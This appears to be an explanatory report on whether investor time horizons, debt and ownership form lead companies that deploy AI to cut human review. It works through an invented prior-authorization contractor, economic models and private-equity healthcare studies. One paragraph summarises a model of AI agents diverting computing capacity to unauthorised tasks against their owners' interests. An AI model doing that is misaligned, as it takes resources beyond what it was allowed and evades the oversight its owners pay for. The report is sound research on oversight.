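# How investor time horizons and ownership structures shape human oversight of deployed AI

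## Who owns the companies that use AI, and what human review means

Companies use artificial intelligence to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether an insurer pays for an operation, whether a bank lends, and which applicants get an interview. About 20% of US firms, and 34% of those in finance and insurance, used AI by May 2026, according to the Census Bureau figures in Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026). An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is called a deployer, while the organisation that built the system is the developer. The deployer chooses how many people check the output, how long each check takes and whether the checker may overrule the system. Paying people to check reduces profit, so the deployer's owners have a stake in these choices. Owners differ considerably in how long they stay invested,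 how much debt they put on the company and how directly they control its managers. It remains unclear whether owners who want fast returns lead deployers to check less.

### Four ways to cut a review

Take an invented contractor that handles prior authorization for health insurers, meaning the decision, before treatment, on whether the insurer will pay. Its software sorts 1,000 requests a day into "approve" and "refuse". A nurse then opens each file, spends six minutes on it and can reverse the recommendation. That takes 100 hours of nursing time a day. At $60 an hour and 250 working days, it costs $1.5 million a year. The contractor could cut this review in four ways:

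- Remove the reviewer. The software's answer goes straight out, and the contractor saves the whole $1.5 million.
- Review only a sample. Nurses open one file in ten, which takes 10 hours a day.
- Shorten the time per case. Nurses still open every file but get two minutes rather than six, which saves $1 million a year.
- Penalise disagreement. Nurses keep their six minutes, but anyone who reverses more than 3% of recommendations loses a bonus. This saves no nursing time. It pays off only if nurses then let more refusals stand and the insurer rewards the contractor for that.

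Any honest description of the process would reveal whether the contractor had removed the nurses or had them check only a sample of files. But if the contractor shortened the checks or penalised nurses for disagreeing, it could still truthfully say that a nurse opens every file.

Human review means that a person checks an automated output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change outcomes. No fixed number of minutes separates real review from nominal review, because two minutes might be enough for a routine scan but far too little for a disputed stay in a nursing home. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that putting a person in every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", and says that staff whose employer measures their speed should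 face no career penalty for overriding the machine.

Regulators define human review in much the same way. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. California's rules, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), call for a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The ICO is stricter than the definition above in requiring review before the decision applies to anyone. The wider definition is more useful for studying owners because a company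 can also save money on appeals and later audits.

Sampling is harder to judge because it reduces coverage but does not always reduce control. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because the cases that nobody opens get no human involvement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies human roles in AI systems, argues that a monitor who can actually intervene may provide better oversight than a person who gives every decision a perfunctory review. Both can be right, since a sample does not help a patient whose file was never opened, but ten hours of careful review may expose a software fault that 1,000 hurried checks would miss.

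Nominal review can arise without anyone ordering it. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO examined automated recruitment tools and often found evidence that the software was making the decisions, although most employers believed that their managers made them with the software's help. In one case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate, whom the tool has marked red, amber or green, but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A large number of applications is enough to cause this. If owners affect review, they may well do so through staffing and workload, without changing the written policy.

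### Forms of ownership

| Form | Who appoints the managers | How the owners earn | How long they usually stay | Who bears the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed shareholders | A board that the shareholders elect | Dividends and a rising share price | Anything from seconds to decades | The company |
| Founder control | The founder, who holds most of the votes | Dividends, share price, often a salary | Often decades | The company; in small firms sometimes the founder too |
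| Private equity | The fund, through a board it controls | Mainly the sale of the company | About six or seven years | The acquired company, including the debt that paid for its purchase |
| Venture capital | Founders and investors, through a shared board | Sale of the stake, with most profit from a few winners | Several years | The company, which usually has little |
| Non-profit | A board of trustees | Nobody may take the surplus | No end date | The organisation |
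| Foundation | A board that the foundation elects | Dividends, which the foundation spends on its purpose | No end date | The company |

Shareholders in a listed company seldom interfere, partly because they can sell at any moment. Strömberg and Thomann (2026) give two more reasons in their research review, *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance*: insider-trading rules discourage large investors from taking board seats, and an investor who supervises managers shares the benefit with everyone who did not. Managers would normally make a decision about nurses' minutes, and owners would influence it through the share price and executives' pay.

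A private equity firm raises a fund from pension funds, endowments, insurers and wealthy people, buys whole companies with the money and later sells them. The fund usually dissolves after ten years, though it can be extended, so the firm plans from the start to sell. Strömberg and Thomann put the median holding period at around six years, and a third of companies stay with the same owner for more than eight. Bain's *Global Private Equity Report* (2026) reports holding periods of about seven years at exit, up from five to six between 2010 and 2021, and counts 32,000 companies worldwide that funds have yet to sell. In the United States, private equity firms own about 13,500 companies, according to PitchBook data cited in FTI Consulting's *Private Equity's Exit Backlog* (2026).

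The fund's managers collect a yearly fee of roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the capital, plus a share of the profit, typically 20%. In an example from *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2009), a $2 billion fund turns its investments into $6 billion, and its managers keep $800 million of the $4 billion profit on top of their fees. The acquired company's board typically has three people from the fund, one or two of the company's own managers and two or three outsiders. The chief executive also gains from a high sale price, since chief executives own 5.5% of the shares on average, according to survey evidence cited by Strömberg and Thomann.

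Venture capital funds are structured like buyout funds, but they buy minority stakes in young companies and mostly pay for growth. Non-profits have no owners who can sell their stakes or keep a surplus, though they still have to balance their budgets. They can also become for-profit. American health maintenance organisations, which combine insurance with managed care, began switching from non-profit to for-profit status in growing numbers in the early 1980s, and for-profit plans soon dominated the market (Rosoff, Field and Orlando, 2025, *The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came*).

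### How a leveraged buyout works

Suppose a fund buys the prior-authorization contractor. The contractor earns $30 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, and the price is ten times that, $300 million. In a leveraged buyout most of this money is borrowed, and the acquired company has to repay it. According to Strömberg and Thomann, debt typically covers about two-thirds of the value in a buyout and about one-third in a listed company. With an assumed interest rate of 8%, the same business looks like this under each arrangement:

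| $ million | One-third debt | Two-thirds debt (buyout) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the business | 300 | 300 |
| Debt | 100 | 200 |
| Owners' equity | 200 | 100 |
| Yearly interest | 8 | 16 |
| Earnings left after interest | 22 | 14 |
| Equity if the value rises 20% | 260 (+30%) | 160 (+60%) |
| Equity if the value falls 20% | 140 (−30%) | 40 (−60%) |

Debt doubles the owners' percentage gain and their percentage loss. It also makes the contractor less able to withstand a bad year. The lenders generally have no claim on the fund, so if the contractor fails, the fund loses its $100 million and no more. Two-thirds debt is within the historical range of 60% to 90% that Kaplan and Strömberg gave in 2009.

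If the contractor cuts its checks from six minutes to two, earnings rise by $1 million a year. If the exit multiple (the sale price divided by yearly earnings) stays at ten, the business sells for $10 million more. That adds 10% to the fund's equity but only 5% to the equity of owners who borrowed less. However, a buyer who expects lawsuits or departing clients will pay a lower multiple. Strömberg and Thomann argue that most buyers are other companies or funds and are sophisticated enough to restrain this kind of behavior, but it is less clear whether they could detect that checks had been cut to two minutes.

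### Horizon, debt, incentives and control

Public debate about "short-term owners" tends to run together four things that can occur separately.

An owner's time horizon is how much longer it will own the company, which determines whether it will still be the owner when the costs of a decision arrive. If the contractor's bad refusals lead to lawsuits within two years, a fund that has just bought the company will bear most of the cost, but a fund in its last year before a sale may not. The time remaining matters more than the average holding period, which at six years is still long compared with a quarterly earnings target.

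Debt puts pressure even on an owner willing to wait indefinitely for returns. The $16 million of interest is due regardless of what the nurses find, and a family firm that has borrowed too much faces the same problem.

The strength of a profit incentive is the share of each extra dollar of profit that goes to the people making the decision. A chief executive who owns 5.5% of the equity would gain about $550,000 from the shorter checks, while the head of a non-profit would gain nothing directly unless the board paid bonuses for savings.

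Control is concentrated when one owner can order a change without others' agreement. This can either strengthen or weaken human review, since a controlling owner can hire nurses as easily as dismiss them.

A buyout usually combines high debt, strong incentives, concentrated control and a planned sale. Venture capital also involves strong incentives and a planned sale, but with little debt and only partial control. A founder may have complete control and never intend to sell. Differences in how companies behave after buyouts would therefore not show that a short horizon was the cause. Strömberg and Thomann find little empirical support for short-termism, the sacrifice of long-run value for results that investors see soon. They do report worse outcomes for customers in some opaque or subsidised markets, which they attribute to strong incentives combined with weak oversight.

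### What a test would need

The question is whether AI output gets less human review after a deployer changes owners than it would have under the old owner. Nobody can observe what the old owner would have done, so researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in acquired firms with the change in similar firms that kept their owners. Suppose review time falls from six minutes to three at acquired contractors and from six to five at the others, perhaps because the software improved everywhere. The estimated effect of the acquisition is (3 − 6) − (5 − 6), or minus two minutes. This estimate is right only if review times in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether they did so before the purchase, but the trends could still have diverged afterwards, because funds choose their targets and may pick a company precisely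 because they see costs to cut. An average can also hide opposite effects in different kinds of buyout. Davis and colleagues compared about 9,800 US buyouts with control firms, and the World Economic Forum's *Are private equity buyouts good for business?* reports that jobs rose 13% where the target was already private and fell 13% where it was listed.

An ideal test would follow the same firms through a change of owner and record what share of AI outputs a person opened, how long each check took, how often reviewers overrode the AI, and what happened to those who did. It would also need the purchase date, the debt, and any software changes, because new owners often upgrade IT. Override rates mean little by themselves, because a low rate may reflect accurate software or nurses who are afraid to override it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a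 high rate does not prove good oversight either. Someone therefore has to read actual cases. Planting files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would be better still.

No public data set appears to combine company ownership with human review of AI. The closest is a survey of 3,500 UK businesses in early 2025 for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published as *AI Adoption Research* (2026). Among the firms that used AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking, 67% a significant amount and 2% none. The results differ by size, sector and region, but the survey doesn't break them down by type of owner. Owners come up mainly in an interview with a manager at a hotel or catering business, who thought the owner would be more likely to approve a £50,000 system if it saved £100,000 within two years. The survey answers are self-reports from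 the person responsible for technology at each firm, and the recruiters whom the ICO examined would probably have reported significant checking too.

Other sources have similar gaps. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites figures for UK finance in which 55% of AI uses involve automated decisions and only 2% are fully autonomous, but these figures don't show how much people do in the remaining cases. According to Grundy and Breaux's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the US Census Bureau now asks firms about AI in 15 business functions and about training and changes to workflow. Those questions are related to human review but don't measure it. Deployers probably do have the relevant data, since the software that shows a nurse a file can log when the nurse opened it and what the nurse decided, but outsiders rarely see such logs.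 *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models the EU's legal requirement that a person be able to override high-risk systems, concludes that a regulator can verify that ability no better than a client can.

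## What economic theory predicts about owners and human review

Without data linking owners to human review, the best available guide is theory about what owners gain by cutting it. Most arguments that profit-driven owners cut too much rest on the owner keeping the savings while someone else bears part of the harm. Depending on the argument, the one harmed may be a customer who can't tell good service from bad, a victim whose damages exceed what the company can pay, or the company's next owner. The planned sale date matters much only when the next owner bears the harm.

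### Work that nobody can write down or count

A government that hires a private contractor can put only part of what it wants into the contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled what happens to the rest. Without breaching the contract, the person running a facility can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, which also lower quality. A contractor who owns the facility needs nobody's permission to cut costs and so ignores the damage. If another $1.00 of effort would save $1.20 but make the service worth $0.90 less, the contractor goes ahead and gains $0.20, while the government loses $0.90. A public employee would need the government's agreement and could gain at most half of the $0.30 difference between the saving and the lost value, which isn't worth $1.00 of effort.

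Human review fits this model well. An insurer's contract with the prior-authorization contractor can require a nurse to open every file, but it can hardly specify how carefully the nurse should read. Hart and colleagues describe a New Jersey detention centre whose operator, ESMOR, hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, even though its contract specified the types of workers it was supposed to hire. To keep review from becoming nominal, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends minimum review budgets and measurable routes for overriding the system. A client could write both into a contract, but the contract still wouldn't specify how carefully the nurse reads.

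In the same model, private owners have a stronger incentive than public employees to improve quality, because owners can bargain for a higher price. The model predicts that costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower. An owner might improve quality by, for example, paying for software that shows the nurse the relevant page of a medical record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort.

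The model's predictions don't depend on when the owner sells. A family that never sells and a fund that sells next year would cut human review equally if both kept every dollar saved. Separating ownership from management doesn't remove the incentive to cut, since owners and managers can share the savings.

A similar problem arises inside the company. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws attention away from the others, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend less time on curiosity and writing. A nurse who spends six minutes on each file reviews 80 files in eight hours. At two minutes each, the nurse reviews 240 and, with a bonus of $1 per file, earns $160 more that day. The employer sees output triple but doesn't see the errors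 the nurse missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about software, where the amount of code that passes a human reviewer doesn't show how closely the reviewer looked.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output. Another remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The contractor could pay some nurses for volume and give others a fixed salary to reread a sample of files. But the same logic applies to managers. A chief executive with a large stake in a company that will soon be sold at a multiple of earnings is in effect paid piece rates for earnings.

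An owner's temptation to cut human review also depends on the kind of work the AI does. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that AI pays for itself even under full review when checking the output costs much less than producing it, as in extracting data from forms, but not when checking costs nearly as much as deciding. If a nurse needs seven minutes to decide a case unaided and six to check the software's answer, the software saves only one minute. An owner who bought the software expecting large savings can then get them only by shortening the check.

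### Selling to someone who cannot see the review

In a perfect market, an owner's time horizon wouldn't matter. If buyers knew that cutting human review would lead to lawsuits in three years, they would pay less for the company today, so even an owner about to sell would bear the cost. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* describes the stock market version of this benchmark, in which even the shortest-term traders gain from a company's long-term investment through the share price. A short horizon can do damage only if today's price doesn't fully reflect future costs.

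In Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, the link breaks because investors can't see everything that managers do. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, and investors, who see only total earnings, use them to forecast the future. Let π be the share of their stock that managers expect to sell soon, r the interest rate, and α the weight that investors give to current earnings in their forecasts. Managers keep raising current earnings until the last extra dollar costs the company this much next year:

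(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

With an interest rate of 10% and α at 0.5 (both chosen for illustration), a manager who isn't selling will give up at most $1.10 next year for an extra dollar now, which is the efficient rate. A manager who expects to sell a tenth of the stock will give up as much as $1.83, and one who expects to sell a fifth will give up as much as $2.75.

In this model, investors expect managers to inflate earnings, so they discount the reported figures. They would apply the same discount to a manager who didn't inflate earnings, which would make that manager's company look worse than it is. Each manager therefore keeps inflating earnings, though all of them would do better if everyone stopped.

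The model applies only to sacrifices that outsiders can't identify. Investors would notice if a company cancelled a new factory, but not if it cut extra spending on serving clients, which is Stein's example of an invisible investment. Accountants record that spending as an ordinary operating cost, as they do nurses' time.

It is less clear how well this describes private equity. A fund usually sells its whole stake at exit, which gives it a stronger motive than a listed company's managers have, but its buyer can inspect the business before paying. Stein also argues that companies with little spare cash face more pressure, because they may soon have to raise money from the same investors they are trying to impress. Leveraged buyouts reduce spare cash. However, Stein points out that either short-termism or the removal of waste could explain the lower costs and investment observed after buyouts.

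### Debt and damages too large to pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Under strict liability, where whoever causes harm must pay regardless of fault, those with very few assets take no care, and care rises with assets.

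Debt has a similar effect. In the earlier buyout example, the contractor's owners had $200 million at stake with one-third debt and $100 million with two-thirds. Suppose the nurses' review costs $1.5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $250 million judgment from 2% to 1%. The review prevents $2.5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth its cost. Owners with $200 million at stake avoid $2 million of expected losses a year, so they keep it. Owners with $100 million at stake avoid only $1 million, so they cut it. They would cut it even if they never intended to sell, because they can lose no more than $100 million. The lenders could lose much of the remainder, which gives them a reason to ask about review before they lend.

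Owners have a stronger incentive to keep human review under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. The indebted owners can then spend $1.5 million on the review and avoid liability, or skip it and face an expected loss of $2 million, so they keep it. But this works only if a court can distinguish real review from nominal review. If the court accepted two minutes per file as proper care, the owners would pay for no more than that.

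Liability insurance can restore a company's incentive to take care if the insurer observes how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, insurance may weaken that incentive. In Shavell's example, an insurer can't tell how well a nuclear power company trains its operators. Human review of AI output may be easier to observe if the insurer demands the software's logs, but a log of how long a file stayed open doesn't prove that anybody read the file.

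### Why some owners may pay for better review

Several of these arguments assume that a company run for profit is run efficiently. Jensen (1989) assumed the opposite in *Active Investors, LBOs, and the Privatization of Bankruptcy*. Because shareholders in a listed company seldom supervise its managers, the managers may waste spare cash on expansion. A buyout replaces these shareholders with a few active investors who have a lot of money at stake, and the buyout's debt forces managers to pay the cash out. Jensen also expected insolvency to cost buyouts less than listed companies, because owners and lenders would have strong reasons to reorganise outside the bankruptcy court. This prediction proved wrong at first, in the early 1990s.

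An owner of this kind might notice sooner than a distracted board that nurses never reverse a refusal, or that appeals are rising, and might then pay for better review. The owner might also abolish a check that catches nothing, so a fall in review hours after a buyout doesn't by itself show that anyone is worse off. But Jensen's argument depends on attentive owners, and *The Agency Costs of Multi-Product Private Equity Suites* argues that it needs reassessment now that private equity firms have become complex global conglomerates.

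Buyers provide another check. A company considering buying the contractor can reread a sample of refused claims and call the insurers that use the contractor. If it finds problems, it can lower its offer by the full expected cost. Reputation extends this check beyond a single sale, since a private equity firm that sells one contractor with hidden liabilities may get worse prices for the next. The firm must also persuade pension funds to invest in its next fund. But reputation works only if people learn about the errors and trace them to the owner who cut review, which may be difficult after five years and two changes of owner.

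Customers could discipline owners in the same way. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the problem they describe disappears if customers can judge quality and choose between competing suppliers, because every loss of quality then lowers the price. They find this assumption plausible for education but probably wrong for health. In prior authorization, the insurer chooses the contractor but the patient is harmed by a wrongful refusal, so even an insurer that could judge quality perfectly might not want more review.

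More verification may also not always be better for the economy as a whole. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models AI agents that divert computing capacity from their owners' work to unauthorised tasks. Owners can pay for verification that reduces the diversion. If every firm verifies more and keeps the same AI capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. Human welfare doesn't necessarily increase, but Pinter finds that shifting some spending from AI capacity to verification can raise it. The model doesn't distinguish between kinds of owner.

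### Venture capital

Shavell's argument applies to young companies backed by venture capital even if they have no debt, because a company with $5 million in the bank can't pay a $50 million judgment.

A shortage of cash also gives owners a reason to cut review, whether or not they plan to sell. Suppose a young company has $5 million left and spends $500,000 a month, of which $100,000 pays for reviewers. It has ten months to find more money, or twelve and a half if it stops paying for reviewers.

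Growth gives owners another reason to limit human review. If each nurse can check 80 files a day, a company that doubles its customers must double its nurses, while the software needs only more computing power. Aghion and Stein (2008) model managers who choose between growth and profit margins and do more of whichever investors currently reward, a multitask problem of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom studied. Their model concerns the stock market, but venture investors often reward growth too. A startup under pressure to grow might keep expensive reviewers as long as they didn't slow down new contracts.

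Venture funds depend on a few big winners, which also makes gambling attractive. Suppose a startup has a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 billion and a 95% chance of failing with nothing left. Dropping review would speed up growth enough to raise the chance of success to 6%, but would cause $12 million of harm whether or not the company succeeds. The expected value of the company rises by $10 million. Its owners pay for the harm only if it succeeds, so they expect to pay about $0.7 million. They gain $9.3 million on average, while society as a whole loses $2 million. A fund with dozens of such companies can accept this gamble repeatedly. Founders, who usually share control, may be more cautious because they have only one company.

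In Stein's model, by contrast, startups gain little by inflating current earnings, because investors can infer little about a company's future from its earnings while its product is unfinished. If α in the earlier illustration were 0.1 rather than 0.5, a manager who expected to sell a tenth of the stock would give up $1.34 next year for an extra dollar now, rather than $1.83. Venture owners should therefore have less reason than owners of mature companies to cut review just to raise this year's profit. A startup that sells to hospitals or banks may need to demonstrate careful review to win its first large customer.

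### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented figures to combine the planned sale, the delay before errors surface and the buyer's knowledge. It is not taken from any of these papers.

Human review costs a company c = $2 million a year and prevents h = $3 million of harm a year. Without review, the company eventually pays for all of this harm through lawsuits, refunds and lost clients, but each year's harm surfaces only D = 3 years later. The owner will sell in T = 5 years at M = 10 times yearly earnings. The buyer detects a fraction q of the hidden harm and reduces its estimate of yearly earnings accordingly.

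Cutting review saves c in each of the T years and adds cM to the sale price. Against that, the owner pays for the harm that surfaces before the sale, which is T − D years' worth, and loses qhM on the price. Ignoring discounting, the owner cuts review if

c(T + M) > h[max(0, T − D) + qM]

The left side is 2 × 15, or $30 million. If the buyer detects a fifth of the harm (q = 0.2), the right side is 3 × (2 + 2), or $12 million. The owner cuts, although review prevents $3 of harm for every $2 it costs. At q = 0.8 both sides equal $30 million and the owner is indifferent. At q = 1 the right side is $36 million and the owner keeps the review. With the other figures unchanged, the sale date affects the decision as follows:

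| Years until the sale | The owner cuts review if the buyer detects less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% of the harm |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 30 | The owner keeps review whatever the buyer detects |

The incentive to cut review is strongest three years before the sale, when the owner can collect three years of savings and leave before any harm surfaces. With one year left, the owner would save less. Setting T = 30 and M = 0 represents an owner who never sells. For this owner, cutting review saves $60 million and costs $81 million, so the owner keeps the review.

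These results depend on strong simplifying assumptions. The formula ignores the three years of harm that has occurred but not surfaced by the day of the sale. If the buyer deducted the same fraction of this backlog, an owner with five years left would be indifferent at about q = 0.62 rather than 0.8. Discounting, by contrast, makes cutting review more attractive. At 10% a year, $3 million of harm that surfaces five years later counts as $1.86 million today, which is less than the $2 million cost of review, so even an owner who never sells would cut review. Such an owner would also cut it if the company paid for only half the harm it causes, because patients who give up after a wrongful refusal never sue.

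A cap on liability can also reverse the result. Suppose the permanent owner can lose at most $50 million and takes the savings out each year so that claimants can't reach them. Cutting human review then saves $60 million and costs $50 million, so the owner cuts it. A long horizon protects review only if the owner will still have to pay for the damage when it occurs.

### Predictions that separate the theories

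Each theory implies a different pattern of cuts:

| Theory | Review should fall most where | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten quality (Hart and colleagues) | Customers can't judge quality or change supplier | Equal cuts where customers can easily do both |
| Measured volume (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Reviewers or their managers earn more for volume or profit | Equal cuts where everyone has fixed pay |
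| Inflated earnings (Stein) | A sale is near, errors surface after it, and buyers can't see the review | Equal cuts where errors surface within days |
| Unpayable damages (Shavell) | Possible damages exceed the owners' equity, whether or not they plan to sell | No change when a company takes on much more debt |
| Better monitoring (Jensen) | Review was catching few errors | More errors reach customers after the cut |
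| Venture pressure | Cash is running out, or hiring reviewers delays growth | Equal cuts at well-funded companies that are growing slowly |

Every type of owner may do less review of errors that are slow to surface. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of verifying AI output as an expert's wage multiplied by the delay before the truth emerges, divided by the expert's experience. The delay may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. The paper argues that as verification becomes unaffordable, deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational". This argument doesn't depend on who owns the company, so a test of whether investor time horizons affect review should compare the gap between owners on slow errors with the gap on fast ones. If funds reviewed 40% of slow cases and other owners 60%, while both reviewed about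 80% of fast cases, that would support the time-horizon explanation. If funds' review rates were 20 percentage points lower for both kinds of case, strong profit incentives or debt would be more likely explanations.

Delayed sales could help separate the effect of debt on human review from the effect of a short horizon. When a fund can't find a buyer and keeps a company for three more years, the horizon lengthens while the debt may stay the same. Review should then recover if it was cut because a sale was approaching, but not if it was cut because of debt. A fund also sometimes makes a company borrow to pay the fund a dividend, which increases debt without necessarily changing the sale date.

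Company accounts are unlikely to settle whether ownership affects human review. Stein warns that managers who inflate earnings will be least likely to cut the spending that accounts report most clearly, such as plant and equipment. Researchers have to look instead for consequences that owners can't easily hide, such as patient deaths or refusals that a court later reverses.

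## Natural experiments on private equity in health care

Health care owners can't easily hide the consequences of cutting staff. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, records what happens to its patients in hospitals and nursing homes, including when they die. Private equity funds have bought hundreds of hospitals and well over a thousand nursing homes, so researchers can follow the same facilities before and after a purchase. The purchases are controversial enough that the American College of Physicians proposed a regulatory framework in May 2026 (AJMC, 2026).

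### Nurses as a stand-in for reviewers

None of these studies measures human review of AI, and the closest thing they measure is nurse staffing. Nurses, like the reviewers at the prior-authorization contractor, are paid to spend time on individual cases, and nursing makes up about half of a nursing home's operating costs. Families can't easily see how much attention a patient gets, and harm from too little of it may look like bad luck. Nurses also check for problems, such as an infected wound or a dose that looks wrong. If funds cut nurses' hours when patients might die as a result, they would probably be willing to cut the hours of people who review insurance files.

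The comparison with AI review is limited, though, partly because nurses deliver care as well as check it. A patient may fall because nobody came to help, even though no check failed, and researchers can't tell from death rates alone whether the harm came from lost care or lost checking. Cutting nurses also reduces what a hospital can do, whereas a contractor that cuts review can process more files. Owners may therefore be more tempted to cut AI review than nursing, but each hour cut may do less harm if the software is usually right.

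Staffing and checking can also move in opposite directions. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* finds that privately run Swedish nursing homes had fewer staff than public ones but scored better on how staff carried out care. Most of the American data end by 2019, before current AI systems existed, so the owners in these studies couldn't replace a nurse's judgement with a language model.

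### Nursing homes

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studies about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The main outcome is whether a Medicare patient died during a short stay or in the 90 days after it. About one in six of the 4.2 million patients in the sample did.

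A difference-in-differences comparison, adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses, shows that the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points after a purchase, about 2% of the average rate. But the homes also began admitting healthier patients, with less dementia and less need for help in daily life. These patients cost less to look after, and Medicare's payments at the time rewarded physical therapy, which healthier people tolerate better. If they were also healthier in ways the records don't capture, the comparison would understate the harm.

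Gupta and colleagues used distance as a substitute for assigning patients to nursing homes by lottery. Most patients choose a home nearby (the median is 4.8 miles away), and a third choose the nearest one. For each patient, the researchers calculated how much further away the nearest private equity home was than the nearest other home. A neighbourhood's figure changes when a fund buys or sells a home there. Among the half of patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the other half. The two halves were almost identical in age, sex and recorded illness.

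A simplified calculation with invented death rates shows how this works. Suppose 17.4% of patients in the half living nearer to a private equity home died, compared with 17.0% in the other half. Living nearer led an extra 20 in every 100 patients to go to a private equity home, so those 20 must account for the whole difference of 0.4 percentage points. Their risk of death must have risen by 0.4 ÷ 0.20, or 2 percentage points. The actual estimate, which also controls for illness, local market, year and the permanent characteristics of each home, is also about 2 points, or 11% of the average death rate.

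This estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depends on distance. With further assumptions, Gupta and colleagues estimate an effect of 2.3 points for the average patient. Patients who were least inclined to use a private equity home appeared to suffer no harm there and may have benefited slightly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that people who compare homes are better protected than those who go to the closest one.

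The published estimate of 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years uses the 11% effect. The same calculation with the 2% effect would give roughly 3,400. There are good reasons to prefer the larger effect. Controlling for neighbourhood income, race and home-ownership barely changed it, and the researchers found almost no effect when they pretended that each purchase had happened earlier than it did. But no test can prove that distance affects deaths only through the choice of nursing home.

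The staffing changes are the most relevant finding for human review. Nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who provide most of the daily care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient, while registered nurses, who are more qualified, worked about 10% more. Total hours fell by only 1.2%. Registered nurses are hard to cut because Medicare considers their availability when it decides whether a home qualifies for payment. They also matter most for the sickest patients, so managers may have assigned skilled staff where they helped most. Deaths rose proportionally more among lower-risk patients than high-risk patients (14% compared with 8%), as one would expect if routine help was lacking. A company deploying AI under similar pressure might keep the senior reviewer whom a regulator asks about and cut the people who read most of the files.

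However, the lost hours explain only a small part of the deaths. Using earlier research on staffing and mortality, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the fall in front-line hours would raise deaths by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of their main estimate. Some of the rest may come from longer stays, since Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days and the acquired homes delayed the discharge of patients who would have left early. Each remaining hour of care may also have become less attentive, which staffing records wouldn't show. Someone who judged these homes by counting staff would have greatly underestimated the harm, and counting reviewers could lead to the same mistake about AI oversight.

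Other nursing-home research has mostly found similar results. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) studied long-stay residents in 302 acquired homes and 9,562 other for-profit homes. After the purchases, residents of the acquired homes made more emergency visits and more hospital visits for conditions that good routine care can often control. However, Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five Ohio chains by Huang and Bowblis, who used a similar distance method and found little evidence of worse quality, though they didn't examine deaths. Gupta and colleagues also cite two studies in which private equity homes did as well as others, or better, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

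### Hospitals

Most hospital mistakes don't kill anyone, so deaths are a crude measure of care. In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) counted preventable harms that began during a hospital stay, such as falls, infections and severe pressure ulcers. They compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought with 259 similar hospitals, from up to three years before the purchase to three years after.

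Relative to the other hospitals, these events rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays, or 25.4%. Patient falls increased by 27.3%. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in a large vein) rose by 37.7%, even though the acquired hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer of them. Infections after certain operations doubled from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 at the acquired hospitals and fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the others. The difference between these two changes is 15.7 per 10,000. With adjustments it is 16.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.3 to 34.2, so chance could explain it.

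Hospitals report these events in their own billing codes. A hospital can't earn more from Medicare by recording them, and a poor record reduces its payments, so deliberate over-reporting seems unlikely. More thorough coding in general could still have raised the count somewhat, and Kannan and colleagues suspect that the acquired hospitals started recording patients' other illnesses more thoroughly.

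The death rate inside the acquired hospitals fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the other hospitals. Their patients were a little younger, and fewer of them also qualified for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The acquired hospitals transferred 12.2% more patients to other hospitals, which moves some deaths to those hospitals' records. By 30 days after discharge, the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

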